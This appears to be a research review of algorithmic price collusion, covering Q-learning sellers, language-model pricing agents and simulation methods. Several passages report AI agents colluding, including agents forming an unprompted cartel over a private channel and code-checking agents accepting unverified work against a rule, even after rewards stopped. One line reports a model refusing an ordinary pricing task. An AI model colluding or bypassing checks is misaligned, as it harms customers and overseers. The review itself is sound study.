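The programs agreed on prices only with the partners they had trained with. When the researchers matched programs from different training runs, the index (here based on prices) dropped from 0.67 to 0.13. They also tested the programs against an opponent that charged a high price but would punish the first price cut forever. Within four rounds, 77 per cent of the programs undercut it. The programs could no longer learn during this test, so it shows that they had no general rule for dealing with a punisher, but not that they couldn't have learned one.

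#### A better way to cheat

The most serious challenge is to the claim that cheating is unprofitable. A forced price cut lasts one round, after which the program returns to its old strategy. A cheat could instead plan several rounds ahead, for example by keeping its price just below the rival's while the rival's price climbs back. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan against each program's fixed table. The plan raised discounted profits by 17.5 per cent on average, and both programs were already doing the best they could in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

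By contrast, Calvano and colleagues had reported that both programs were playing a best response in about half of their runs, that the average loss from not doing so was 0.2 per cent, and that even a smart opponent would have little scope to exploit them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this earlier calculation considered only one-round changes from the prices the sellers reached, which would miss a plan spanning several rounds.

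Part of the gap comes from differences in training. The new programs trained for a fixed two million rounds with regular restarts. When the researchers instead trained five pairs until their behaviour was stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 per cent. Five pairs are too few for a reliable figure, so the obvious next step would be to repeat the calculation on several hundred. So far, there is good evidence that a single price cut is unprofitable, but it is doubtful that the programs' strategies would deter a competitor that could plan.

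Calvano and colleagues, like Klein, suggest that regulators could test a firm's pricing program directly, which they cannot do with a manager's mind. If they only forced a price cut, they could mistake a return to the usual price for a threat. In a better test, they would also force a price increase, change the program's opponent and calculate the most profitable way to cheat.

### Is the learning fast enough?

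If a round lasts five minutes, 850,000 rounds take about eight years. With hourly price changes, a million rounds would take 114 years. Den Boer and colleagues conclude in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learners can learn collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective. With a discount factor of 0.95, a firm gives profit 100 rounds from now only 0.6 per cent of the weight of profit today, so it has no reason to accept hundreds of thousands of rounds of random prices to reach a high price. Den Boer and colleagues also object that both competitors must commit to the same algorithm and start it at the same time.

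Part of the delay is inherent in how the programs learn. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that programs cannot learn to collude while they explore at random, because a rival that picks random prices cannot punish anyone.

Calvano and colleagues offer two replies. Profits begin to rise long before behaviour settles, and a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. To test the second, they paired trained programs with new opponents and let them keep learning without random exploration. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then regained most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. That is still tens of thousands of rounds in which a firm would be losing money while serving real customers. Pretraining therefore shortens the process but doesn't let a program collude with a new opponent from the start.

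Other algorithms may learn to collude faster than Q-learning. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* tests more advanced learners in the same kind of market, and in some runs they reached collusive prices and mutual best responses much sooner. The objection that collusion takes too long to learn therefore applies strongly to Q-learning, which few people expect firms to use in this simple form, but less to pricing software in general.

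### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. According to Harrington (2024), many stations adopted a program from the data company a2i Systems. Petrol is well suited to studying pricing software because stations sell nearly the same product and may change their prices several times a day.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden, lasting changes in how a station set its prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became available. Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, since a station might buy the software because its margins were already changing. They therefore used adoption by a station's headquarters to predict adoption by the station, because a decision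 at headquarters is less likely to depend on conditions at one local station.

Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In two-station markets, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only if both stations adopted pricing algorithms. Klein cites their 2020 draft for an average increase of 28 per cent where both did, and adds that the increase was gradual, as it would be if the programs were learning.

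The comparison with monopoly stations weakens the most innocent explanation, that the software merely predicted demand better, because better predictions should have helped a station with no competitors too. The effect also required both stations to adopt the software, as we would expect from tacit collusion, since a seller cannot sustain a high price alone.

The field data are good evidence of harm to drivers, but they can't establish whether the programs taught themselves to collude. Assad and colleagues could observe prices but not the software's rules, and nobody forced a station to cut its price to see how its neighbour would respond. Another possible explanation is that a supplier shared by two stations designed its program knowing that it would often compete against itself. Klein describes a theoretical model by Harrington in which this alone raises prices.

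### High prices without threats

Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes theoretical work that shows why a regulator's ban on programs that can make threats may not prevent collusion.

Regret is the extra profit a seller could have made by choosing differently, given what its rival did. A *no-swap-regret* algorithm guarantees that, in the long run, a seller could not have earned more by consistently replacing one of its prices with another, such as charging $4 whenever it had charged $5. If two sellers both use such algorithms, they reach an equilibrium of the one-round game, where threats of later punishment don't work. Jason Hartline and two graduate students showed in 2024 that in a pricing market this leads to competitive prices.

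Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues asked what happens if only one seller uses such an algorithm. The other draws its price at random with fixed probabilities and never reacts, so it cannot threaten anyone. Prices can still stay high, as a small example shows. Suppose production is free and a customer who will pay up to $10 buys from the cheaper seller. The non-learning seller charges $10 in 40 per cent of rounds, $5 in another 40 per cent and $4 in the remaining 20 per cent. The learning seller can undercut any of these prices by a cent.

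| Learning seller's price | How often it makes the sale | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| $9.99 | 40% | $4.00 |
| $4.99 | 80% | $3.99 |
| $3.99 | 100% | $3.99 |

The learner earns the most by charging $9.99. The fixed seller then makes the sale whenever it charges $5 or $4, and earns $2.80 a round on average. Customers pay $6.80 on average, although production costs nothing and competition between two learners would push the price close to zero.

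The fixed seller does have regret, because in hindsight it could have made every sale in a long series of rounds at $9.99 by charging $9.98. But if it had always charged $9.98, the learner would have started to undercut it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that some pairs of strategies of this general kind form an equilibrium at near-monopoly prices. Neither seller can gain by switching to a different algorithm, and their profits are nearly equal.

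This outcome doesn't fit the definition of tacit collusion based on reward and punishment, because the fixed seller would not respond to a price cut. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition may need to include strategies without explicit threats. Hartline disagrees, and told Quanta Magazine that collusion is "a two-way thing" and that a single player must be able to choose not to collude. The learner in the example is only responding as well as it can to its rival's prices, and it would compete if it faced another learner.

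Hartline's narrower definition makes it easier to say who is at fault, but customers still pay the same high price. He proposes banning every pricing algorithm that lacks the no-swap-regret property, and he and his students have devised a way to check for the property without reading the code. The ban would cover the fixed seller in the example, but it would also cover firms whose pricing is merely unsophisticated. Aaron Roth, who co-wrote the no-threats result, points out that being unsophisticated has not historically been illegal.

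## Collusion among language-model sellers

The main practical objection to the idea that Q-learners will collude in real markets is that they learn slowly. This objection does not apply to a language model, which is already trained when a firm starts to use it.

### Two prompts and two price levels

Fish and colleagues first had five models from 2023 set prices in a market with no competitor, because a model that prices badly on its own is of little use for studying competition. Only GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three of its runs. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, in one on the grounds that its advice might take advantage of consumers. They then put two GPT-4 sellers into the 300-round pricing market, where the Nash price is $1.47 and the monopoly price, which maximises joint profit, is $1.92. They varied the currency unit in case the model treats large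 and small numbers differently, and converted the results back to a scale on which a unit costs $1 to make.

Both sellers in a run received the same instructions, in one of two versions. Each version made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore different strategies. The first, P1, repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The second, P2, suggested risky or aggressive experiments and added that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Neither mentioned cooperation, retaliation or price wars.

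Both versions, with 21 runs each, led to prices above the Nash level over the last 50 rounds. P2 sellers charged $1.69 on average, and their profits imply a collusion index of about 0.55. P1 sellers charged substantially more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and earned close to the monopoly profit.

The remark about undercutting gave the P2 agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether pricing below the competitor would sell more, agents with either prompt answered yes all 20 times. The remark may still have cost the P2 sellers much of their extra profit, though the two prompts also differed in how far they encouraged risk.

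Wording had an even larger effect in auctions. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same amount to both, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. In the one-round equilibrium, both bid the full value and gain nothing. If both bid almost nothing and split the wins, each would earn 50 per cent of the item's value. When reminded that lower bids mean lower payments, the agents earned 11.5 per cent on average. When reminded that higher bids win more often, they bid roughly the full value and earned 0.6 per cent. Each result comes from 12 runs.

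In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, using P1 and a high level of reasoning. The average price was $1.79 and the median $1.72. The average profit implies a collusion index of 0.43. The newer model still priced well above the Nash level, but it was less profitable than GPT-4 had been with the same instructions.

### Does worry about price wars raise prices?

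The agents' written plans suggest that prices were high partly because the agents were trying to avoid price wars. Only 239 of the plans' 88,419 sentences mention a price war, but 221 of those are about avoiding one, and about 60 per cent of the 221 came from P1 agents.

To test whether such thoughts affect prices, Fish and colleagues transplanted them into agents' plans. They rewound each run to a point between rounds 2 and 13, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its file of insights and had it choose a price again. Prices were 3.9 cents higher on average than in the original runs. The rise was 5.8 cents for P2 agents and 2.0 cents for P1 agents, which may already have been cautious. Transplanting sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 3.8 cents. Erasing the insights cannot explain both results, because both experiments included it and prices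 rose in one but fell in the other.

The text in an agent's notes therefore influences its price. It is less clear that worry about a price war is the cause, because all three transplanted sentences also advised against cutting prices. An agent could have followed the advice and ignored the reason. A useful control would be to transplant the same advice without mentioning a price war.

The agents also retaliated, but only mildly. Fish and colleagues estimated how each price depended on both prices from the previous round. When its competitor's price fell by 10 cents, a P1 agent lowered its own by about 1 cent in the next round, and about half of any change carried over from each round to the next. P2 agents responded about a fifth as strongly, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. The researchers consider this consistent with a reward-and-punishment scheme.

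Retaliation this weak would not by itself deter a price cut, though. Suppose two P1 sellers both charge $1.80 and one charges $1.70 for a single round. By the demand formula, the seller that cuts its price gains about $2.80 in a market of 100 possible sales, and the rival's fading response later costs it only about $1.10. The agents may react more strongly to a sudden cut than to ordinary price movements, so the direct test would be to force a cut, as Calvano and colleagues did with Q-learners. If the response is always this weak, the sellers are keeping prices high to avoid a punishment that would cost them little.

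Like Q-learners, language models set high prices and retaliate in a way that fades over time. GPT-4 reached high prices within 300 rounds, without the long training that Q-learners need. A language model's prices could also change with the wording of its prompt, which a Q-learner doesn't have.

The effect of patience is harder to compare between Q-learners and language models. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the Q-learners' discount factor to 0.35, most of the collusion disappeared. Fish and colleagues added a statement to P2 that earlier profit is always better than later profit, and the average price hardly changed, from $1.689 to $1.685. The agents' plans also became 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. But any seller with a discount factor below 1 prefers earlier profit, so even a perfectly rational seller could follow this instruction and keep its price high.

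### Do differences between sellers break collusion?

Keppo and colleagues represented patience as a discount factor stated in each seller's prompt, 0.95 for patient sellers and 0 for short-sighted ones. All the sellers ran on an open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, except in one experiment that paired it with a smaller version. Each price below is an average over ten runs.

| Two sellers | Average price | Rise above the Nash price |
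|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| Both patient, one on a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, only one sees the other's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Both short-sighted | $1.47 | about 0% |

Keppo and colleagues had predicted that unequal patience and unequal data would both weaken collusion. If a seller's rival notices a price cut only with probability ρ, the condition for holding a high price becomes

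δ ≥ (*D* − *M*)/[*D* − *M* + ρ(*M* − *N*)],

where *M* is now the profit at whatever high price the sellers are trying to hold, *D* the profit from cutting and *N* the Nash profit. When ρ is 1, this is the same condition as before. In the example with prices of $1.50 and $1.90, the threshold rises from 0.26 to 0.59 if the rival notices only a quarter of cuts.

The formula also implies that a seller with a discount factor of 0.95 should hold its price even if its rival notices just 2 per cent of price cuts. The theory can therefore explain the experiment only if the seller with less data noticed almost none of its rival's cuts, even though it could see its own sales. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, this seller settled on $1.60 and did not respond when its rival changed its price. The rival settled on $1.55 and took the larger share of sales.

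Pairing a language model with a trained Q-learner also kept prices low, between 2 and 8 per cent above the Nash level, and prices never settled. Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between algorithms disrupt collusion. But Q-learners also fail to keep prices high when paired with Q-learners they did not train with, so the cause may be the Q-learner's narrow training rather than incompatibility with language models.

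#### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient sellers, and report that prices with five were only 3 per cent above the competitive level. They measured this against $1.47, the Nash price for two sellers, but the Nash price falls to $1.33 with four. The last two columns below give the correct comparison for each number of sellers, calculated from the demand formula.

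| Sellers | Average price | Rise above $1.47 | Rise above the Nash price for that number | Distance from Nash to monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% | 26% |

Adding a fourth and fifth seller lowers prices, but not close to the competitive level. Even the 15 per cent is probably too low, because the five sellers' prices never settled and the $1.51 figure averages only the lowest price in each run's final round. The three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price of $2.00, but they may not have worked it out, since several sellers could easily choose the same round number.

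#### The same test with another model

Keppo and colleagues repeated some of their two-seller experiments with GPT-5-mini, running each five times. Two patient sellers charged $2.31, a patient and a short-sighted seller charged $2.00, and two sellers with unequal data charged $2.09. The researchers again interpret the lower prices as a sign that differences between sellers weaken collusion.

But all three prices are above the monopoly price of $1.92, so the lower ones are more profitable. If both sellers charge the average price, the collusion index is about 0.14 for the two patient sellers and 0.96 for the pair with one patient and one short-sighted seller. Unequal patience therefore made this pair's collusion far more successful, measured by profit.

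#### Four models from four companies

Lee varied the model instead of the instructions. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds. They used a shortened version of P1 and saw prices from the last 20 rounds. Lee used each company's cheapest model: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-5 nano, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The table shows averages for the last 50 rounds of each of 20 runs. The Nash price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05.

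| Four sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 0.79 | $1.91 | 19 |
| All Gemini | 0.72 | $2.29 | 19 |
| All DeepSeek | 0.24 | $1.51 | 14 |
| All GPT | −0.15 | $2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | $2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | $1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | $1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | $1.41 | 5 |

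The GPT sellers earned less than the Nash profit, but their customers did not benefit, because prices usually drifted so high that many of them stopped buying. The three pairings of GPT with another model had indices between −0.11 and 0.35, and only 6 of their 60 runs settled.

Mixing models made no reliable difference overall. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Gemini seemed to raise the index, and Claude seemed to lower it when Gemini was absent, but the evidence for any one pairing is weak after allowing for the number of comparisons. The evidence that mixing reduced collusion is strongest for the market with one seller of each model.

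The models' opening prices explain much of the pattern. Every Gemini seller opened at $3.00 and every Claude seller at $2.50. Prices then usually fell for up to about 30 rounds and stopped, so markets that started higher tended to end higher. In four of the all-Gemini runs, prices froze at the $3.00 opening price, and each seller earned less than half its Nash profit. The agents nevertheless described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

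This behaviour fits the strict definition of tacit collusion poorly, because the high prices of Gemini and Claude seem to come more from inertia than from a threat of retaliation. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini seller, the seller lowered its own price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time. Claude sellers did so 18 per cent of the time. Rivals could therefore undercut them with little risk of retaliation. In markets with two Gemini sellers, the DeepSeek sellers charged $1.79 to Gemini's $1.85 and earned more.

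Lee's data also complicate the explanation based on price wars. DeepSeek's notes mentioned price wars in 53 per cent of cases and Claude's in 4 per cent, yet the Claude markets were far more profitable for sellers. DeepSeek may have mentioned price wars so often because they were happening in its markets.

#### What would settle the disagreement

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Keppo and colleagues mainly varied the sellers' goals and information, while Lee varied the model and kept the instructions the same. When Keppo and colleagues did vary the model, by pairing a large version with a small one, prices barely fell. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied firms that choose quantities instead of prices, and also found that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as identical pairs. A regulator could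 not count on firms' buying from different AI companies to weaken collusion, but differences in patience or data might help.

The comparison is imperfect because the designs differ in other ways. Keppo and colleagues mostly used two sellers and a reasoning model, while Lee used four sellers with little or no reasoning. Keppo and colleagues also ended a run once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds. Lee decided against early stopping because in a pilot it would have missed late changes in some markets.

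A combined experiment would give each of Lee's models both patient and short-sighted instructions, and both full and partial data, in markets of two and four sellers. All runs would be the same length, and the researchers would report profits as well as prices. If inertia keeps prices high, hiding rivals' prices after round 30 should make little difference, because the sellers are hardly responding to them by then. If the threat of retaliation keeps prices high, they should start to fall once rivals' prices are hidden.

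### Private messages and divided markets

Sellers in the experiments above could communicate only through their prices. Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight profit-maximising agents, who all paid the same wholesale price, and gave some groups a private channel. The agents with a channel began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote to the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. They formed an ordinary cartel rather than colluding tacitly, and no one had instructed them to collude.

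Without the channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but matching prices are weak evidence of it, because sellers with the same costs and similar goods would also match one another under fierce competition, at a price close to cost. How far the agents' prices settled above the wholesale price matters more.

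Firms can also collude by dividing a market between them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues summarise a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which two firms run by GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo chose how much to make of two products. In one version, each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and each had a different cheaper product. Without communicating, the firms came to specialise in their cheaper products in all ten runs. The low-cost firm often made about 80 units of a product and its rival about 5.

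Some specialisation is normal competition, because a firm with lower costs should produce more. The price of each product is 100 minus half its total output, so the Nash quantities are about 47 and 27. Firms that split output 80 to 5 have divided the market much more unevenly, but they have also overproduced. They make 85 units instead of 73, so customers pay 57.5 rather than the competitive equilibrium price of 63.3, and each firm earns almost exactly its equilibrium profit. A successful cartel would have made 60 units of each product and sold them at 70.

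### What would the same model charge if it were not colluding?

Struski and colleagues, whose language-model traders failed to reach equilibrium in Smith's auction, argue that a high price is evidence of collusion only if the same agents would charge the competitive price when not colluding. Otherwise, the high price may just be a mistake.

Language-model sellers in the pricing experiments sometimes priced too high or too low by mistake. The GPT sellers in Lee's study followed a rule of staying near their rivals' prices and drifted far above the monopoly price, without calculating profit in their plans. In the study by Keppo and colleagues, two short-sighted GPT-5-mini sellers charged about $1.05, only 5 cents above cost. By the demand formula, either could have more than tripled its profit by raising its own price to about $1.33. These two sellers missed the Nash price by 42 cents with no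 reason to collude, so when a model does have a reason to collude, a price away from Nash could still be a mistake.

The best answer to the objection is a control group in which the same model sets prices but has no reason to consider future profits. Keppo and colleagues' two short-sighted DeepSeek sellers charged $1.47, exactly the Nash price, so the 22 per cent rise among patient sellers is good evidence that patience raised prices. The same control failed with GPT-5-mini, so the size of its price rise is much weaker evidence. Fish and colleagues showed that GPT-4 finds the best price when it has no competitor. That rules out plain incompetence, but finding an equilibrium against a changing rival is harder.

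In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) set out to test whether collusion continues after the reason for it has gone, but the project stopped because it lacked a competitive benchmark. Cahyono tried two markets with GPT-6-Luna, one using Fish and colleagues' prompts and the other a double auction in which sellers could chat. Fresh agents did not reliably behave competitively in either market, so Cahyono could not have distinguished lasting collusion from inertia.

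### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Cahyono studies collusion in a code-checking task rather than in a market. Two agents each check a piece of code for bugs, then decide whether to accept the other's conclusion. A rule forbids accepting without the partner's complete work record. The record runs to thousands of characters and the agents can send only a few hundred, so they should always reject. But an agent earns 10 points for accepting correct work or rejecting incorrect work, and accepting usually earns more. Cahyono counts it as collusion when both agents accept.

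For each of three models, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs of agents once collusion had formed, then resumed each history under different conditions. Pairs that were told rewards had stopped still colluded in 56 per cent of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 97 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 100 per cent with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every case.

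When one agent was replaced with a new one and no rewards were given, the new agent never accepted unverified work, but its experienced partner still did in 56 to 99 per cent of its verdicts, depending on the model. With rewards, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Cahyono's agents had learned that a summary is good enough, and they could apply this with any partner, unlike Q-learners, which are tied to the partner they trained with.

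Collusion may be too strong a word for this workaround, which the agents adopted because they could not both obey the rule and approve good work. When Cahyono let complete records through and planted faulty work, the colluding agents accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

The result suggests that persistence in a market may be found in the notes and history in each seller's prompt. Wiping a seller's notes might have less effect there, however, because everyone could still see the history of high prices.

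### Prompt bans and outside enforcement

A firm or regulator could tell the agents not to collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared such a ban with outside enforcement in a quantity market like Lin's. They scored each run from 0 to 4 by how far the firms' specialisation and the concentration of each product exceeded the Nash level.

In the first condition, the firms had no rule. In the second, each firm's prompt banned collusion and market division. In the third, software checked the public output figures every round and could warn a firm, fine it between 35 and 100 per cent of its profit for the round, or suspend it. Each condition had 90 runs, spread over three models and the three possible pairs of them.

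| | No rule | Ban in the prompt | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with the highest score, 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Enforcement lowered the average score for every model and pair. The ban had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini firms' score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under the ban.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the difference in terms of incentives. A ban without a penalty does not reduce the gain from colluding. A fine deters collusion if the fine times the probability of detection is at least as large as that gain. If colluding adds $500 to a round's profit and the software detects half of all cases, the fine must be at least $1,000.

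Cahyono also tested a penalty, which had no significant effect. Agents lost 10 points for each unverified acceptance, but this only cancelled the 10 points they earned for accepting correct work, so they had little to lose by accepting. Adding an audit message that named the violation reduced collusion to 19 per cent with GPT-6-Luna, but only to 82 and 86 per cent with the other two models. Fines that take a firm's whole profit are a much stronger deterrent.

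The enforcement trial has two weaknesses. The software punished the specialisation and concentration that the score measures, so firms could lower their score by staying just below its thresholds. Prices would be a better test of whether customers benefited, especially since Lin's firms could divide a market and still sell cheaply. Firms under enforcement also received a notice every round with their status and advice on how to recover from a penalty. A run with the notices but no fines would show how much of the improvement came from the advice.

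Banning collusion in the prompt did work in another experiment. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, without explaining how, their average price fell from $2.31 to $1.04. Both studies used a GPT-5 mini model, so the choice of model cannot fully explain the different results. The type of market may matter more. A seller that sets prices has an obvious way to obey, which is to charge less. A firm that chooses quantities has a legitimate reason to concentrate on the product it makes most cheaply, which conflicts with a ban on dividing the market.

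Obeying the ban also sharply reduced the pricing agents' profits. At $1.04, each earned about a tenth of what it would have made in ordinary competition, so few firms would keep such an instruction voluntarily. Keppo and colleagues add that a regulator might be unable to verify that a firm's prompt contained the instruction. Asking the model would not help much. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, it said it would not.

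## When a result about one kind of agent is evidence about another

A finding about one kind of agent carries over when it is also good evidence about another kind. For example, Q-learning programs and GPT-4 both kept prices above the Nash level, but researchers know this because they tested both. Whether a finding carries over matters most before anyone has tested the second kind of agent, when a firm or regulator has only the older result.

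### Institutions, learning and method

The older simulations offer lessons about institutions, learning processes and research methods. Each kind of lesson supports a different inference about language models, and each inference has a different weak point.

A lesson about an institution links a set of rules to an outcome. Gode and Sunder's work on random traders suggests this argument:

1. Random traders that refuse losses realise nearly all the gains from trade in a continuous double auction.
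2. The auction's rules and the refusal of losses are enough to produce that outcome.
3. Language-model traders can refuse losses and trade under the same rules.
4. Therefore language-model traders will realise nearly all the gains too.

Premise 2 is the most likely to fail, because the result may depend on a property of the simple agents that nobody listed. The GPT-5.4 traders in Smith's market held out for better prices, which random traders don't do, and realised only about half of the gains from trade.

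A lesson about a learning process links a way of learning to an outcome. Critics of the pricing research relied on one when they argued that collusion takes too long to learn:

1. Q-learning sellers need hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach high prices.
2. They need so many because they start with no idea which prices are good and correct one estimate per round.
3. Language-model sellers start and learn in the same way.
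4. Therefore language-model sellers will need as many rounds.

Premise 3 fails here. A language model has already learned about pricing from its training text, and GPT-4 reached high prices within 300 rounds. Lessons about learning are the least likely to hold when the kind of agent changes, because the learning procedure changes too.

A lesson about method concerns how researchers go wrong. The rerun of Axelrod's metanorms model gives an example:

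1. The norm held in Axelrod's five short runs but usually collapsed in long ones.
2. The mistake was to rely on a few short runs, which researchers can do with any kind of agent.
3. Researchers can run language-model societies often enough, and for long enough, to catch the same mistake.
4. Therefore they should do so before they announce that a norm lasts.

Premise 3 may fail because of cost. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, consider a modest simulation of 100 agents that makes 100,000 calls to a language model over 100 steps. With very short messages and OpenAI's lowest prices of June 2025, one run costs about $5. At that rate, a million steps would cost about $50,000. The rerun of Axelrod's model consisted of 1,000 runs of up to a million generations each. Companies also withdraw old models, so a researcher may be unable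 to repeat an experiment even with enough money.

### Aligning two models

The simplest way to test an older simulation was to rebuild it from its published description and check whether it gave the same results. In *Aligning Simulation Models*, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) tried a harder test. They took two models that different people had built for different purposes and tested whether one could reproduce the other's results. They called this alignment, or "docking".

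The target was Axelrod's model of how culture spreads among villages on a square grid. In the main version, each village has five attributes, such as dress or language, and each attribute takes one of 15 values. The program randomly picks a village, one of its neighbours and an attribute. If the two villages match on that attribute, the first copies the second's value for another attribute on which they differ. Similar neighbours therefore influence each other often, and neighbours with nothing in common never do. The run ends when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different. Axelrod found, surprisingly, that the number of distinct cultural regions first rises with the size of the grid and then falls.

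Epstein and Axtell switched off most of Sugarscape, fixed its agents in place and gave them Axelrod's copying rule. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the modified Sugarscape's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of Axelrod's model. In the remaining comparison, on a 20 by 20 grid, Axelrod's model averaged 16.25 regions and the modified Sugarscape averaged 9.23.

The cause was how each program chose which agent acted next, a difference the team had noticed but judged too small to matter. Sugarscape worked through a shuffled list, so every agent acted once before any acted twice. Axelrod's program picked an agent at random from the full group each time, so some acted repeatedly while others waited. Once Sugarscape picked agents as Axelrod's program did, all 12 comparisons matched.

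Axtell and colleagues distinguish three standards of agreement. Two models are numerically identical if they produce the same figures, distributionally equivalent if their results are statistically indistinguishable, and relationally equivalent if their results move in the same direction when a condition changes. Even the failed comparison met the relational standard, because both models produced fewer regions on the 20 by 20 grid than on the 10 by 10 grid.

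The most anyone can reasonably expect between simple programs and language models is relational equivalence, meaning that a change in conditions moves both sets of results in the same direction. In pricing markets, for example, Q-learners colluded less with each added seller. Keppo and colleagues' DeepSeek sellers also colluded less in groups of four and five than in pairs, but they colluded more in groups of three.

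Alignment also lets researchers change one part of a model at a time. When Axtell and colleagues let 100 Sugarscape agents move again but kept Axelrod's copying rule, the average final number of cultures fell from about 21 to 1.1. The whole exercise took Axelrod and Axtell about 60 hours between them, not counting the writing.

### Replacing one rule with a language model

Vidler and Walsh (2025), in *Shifting Power*, made this kind of swap in a simulated market for Australian government bonds, where dealers trade with clients. In the original version, each client was available at random, 20 per cent of the time on average. In the new version, GPT-4o mini read each client's holdings and decided whether the client wanted to trade. Average availability was nearly the same, at 22.8 per cent.

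The average agent lasted 1,136 of a possible 1,500 steps with the random rule and 365 with the language model. The share of clients' assets that changed hands was 90 per cent with the random rule and 7 per cent with the language model.

Vidler and Walsh blame clusters of refusals, which leave dealers with nobody to trade with. In stretches of ten decisions, the share of clients who agreed to trade ranged from none to all. That range is weak evidence of clustering, because such extremes can occur by chance in a long simulation. Clients agreed 57 per cent of the time overall, so if their decisions were independent, about one stretch in 4,600 would be all refusals. The language model may also have changed which clients traded, since it could see their holdings. A useful test would be to replay the same answers in shuffled order. If the market recovered, the pattern of refusals would be the cause.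 Whatever the cause, matching a simple rule's average rate of agreement is not enough to reproduce its market.

### Varying the wording

Researchers tested how sensitive the older models were to their settings with parameter sweeps, rerunning a model with many values of each setting, as Calvano and colleagues did with Q-learners. A language-model agent's prompt is also a setting, but nobody can list all its possible values.

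In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of small changes using Llama models that are now obsolete. They started from a standard mathematical model in which each agent adopts the average opinion of neighbours whose views are close enough to its own. Language-model agents then did the same task in words, reading posts about free markets and planned economies and writing an updated opinion, which a further prompt turned back into a number. The researchers counted how often the agent ended up on the wrong side of the issue.

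In one setting with 20 agents, the error rate was 11.8 per cent when the prompt asked whether an opinion's sign was 1, with −1 as the answer otherwise. It rose to 44.0 per cent when the prompt asked whether the sign was 1 or −1. The same change added between 3 and 14 percentage points in three other settings. Removing the line breaks and apostrophes from Llama 3's prompts reduced its average error from 2.1 to 1.2 points on a scale from −5 to 5.

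Ju and colleagues conclude that simulations this sensitive to wording yield no insight for theory. But the rewording changed only the prompt that converted opinions into numbers, so the agents' opinions may have been the same and only the measurement failed. That is still a serious fault, though easier to fix than an agent whose behaviour changes with the phrasing.

Changing only the layout of a prompt can change how newer models behave. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. Every prompt described the agent as strategic and out to maximise its payoff, but the description was laid out as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, their cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the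 list than with the prose. The largest gap between layouts was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

The effect was just as strong against a program that always cooperates. GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points a round more with the table than with the prose. Cooperating with such a program earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so this is the largest possible gap. The model must have defected in nearly every round with the table and cooperated in nearly every round with the prose. Either choice can seem to maximise payoff when the opponent's strategy is unknown, and the layout may change which one the model treats as best.

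Other details hardly mattered. Changing how the prompt displayed past rounds mostly moved cooperation by less than 10 points. Researchers therefore can't tell in advance which details to test. Testing only DeepSeek would also have missed the problem.

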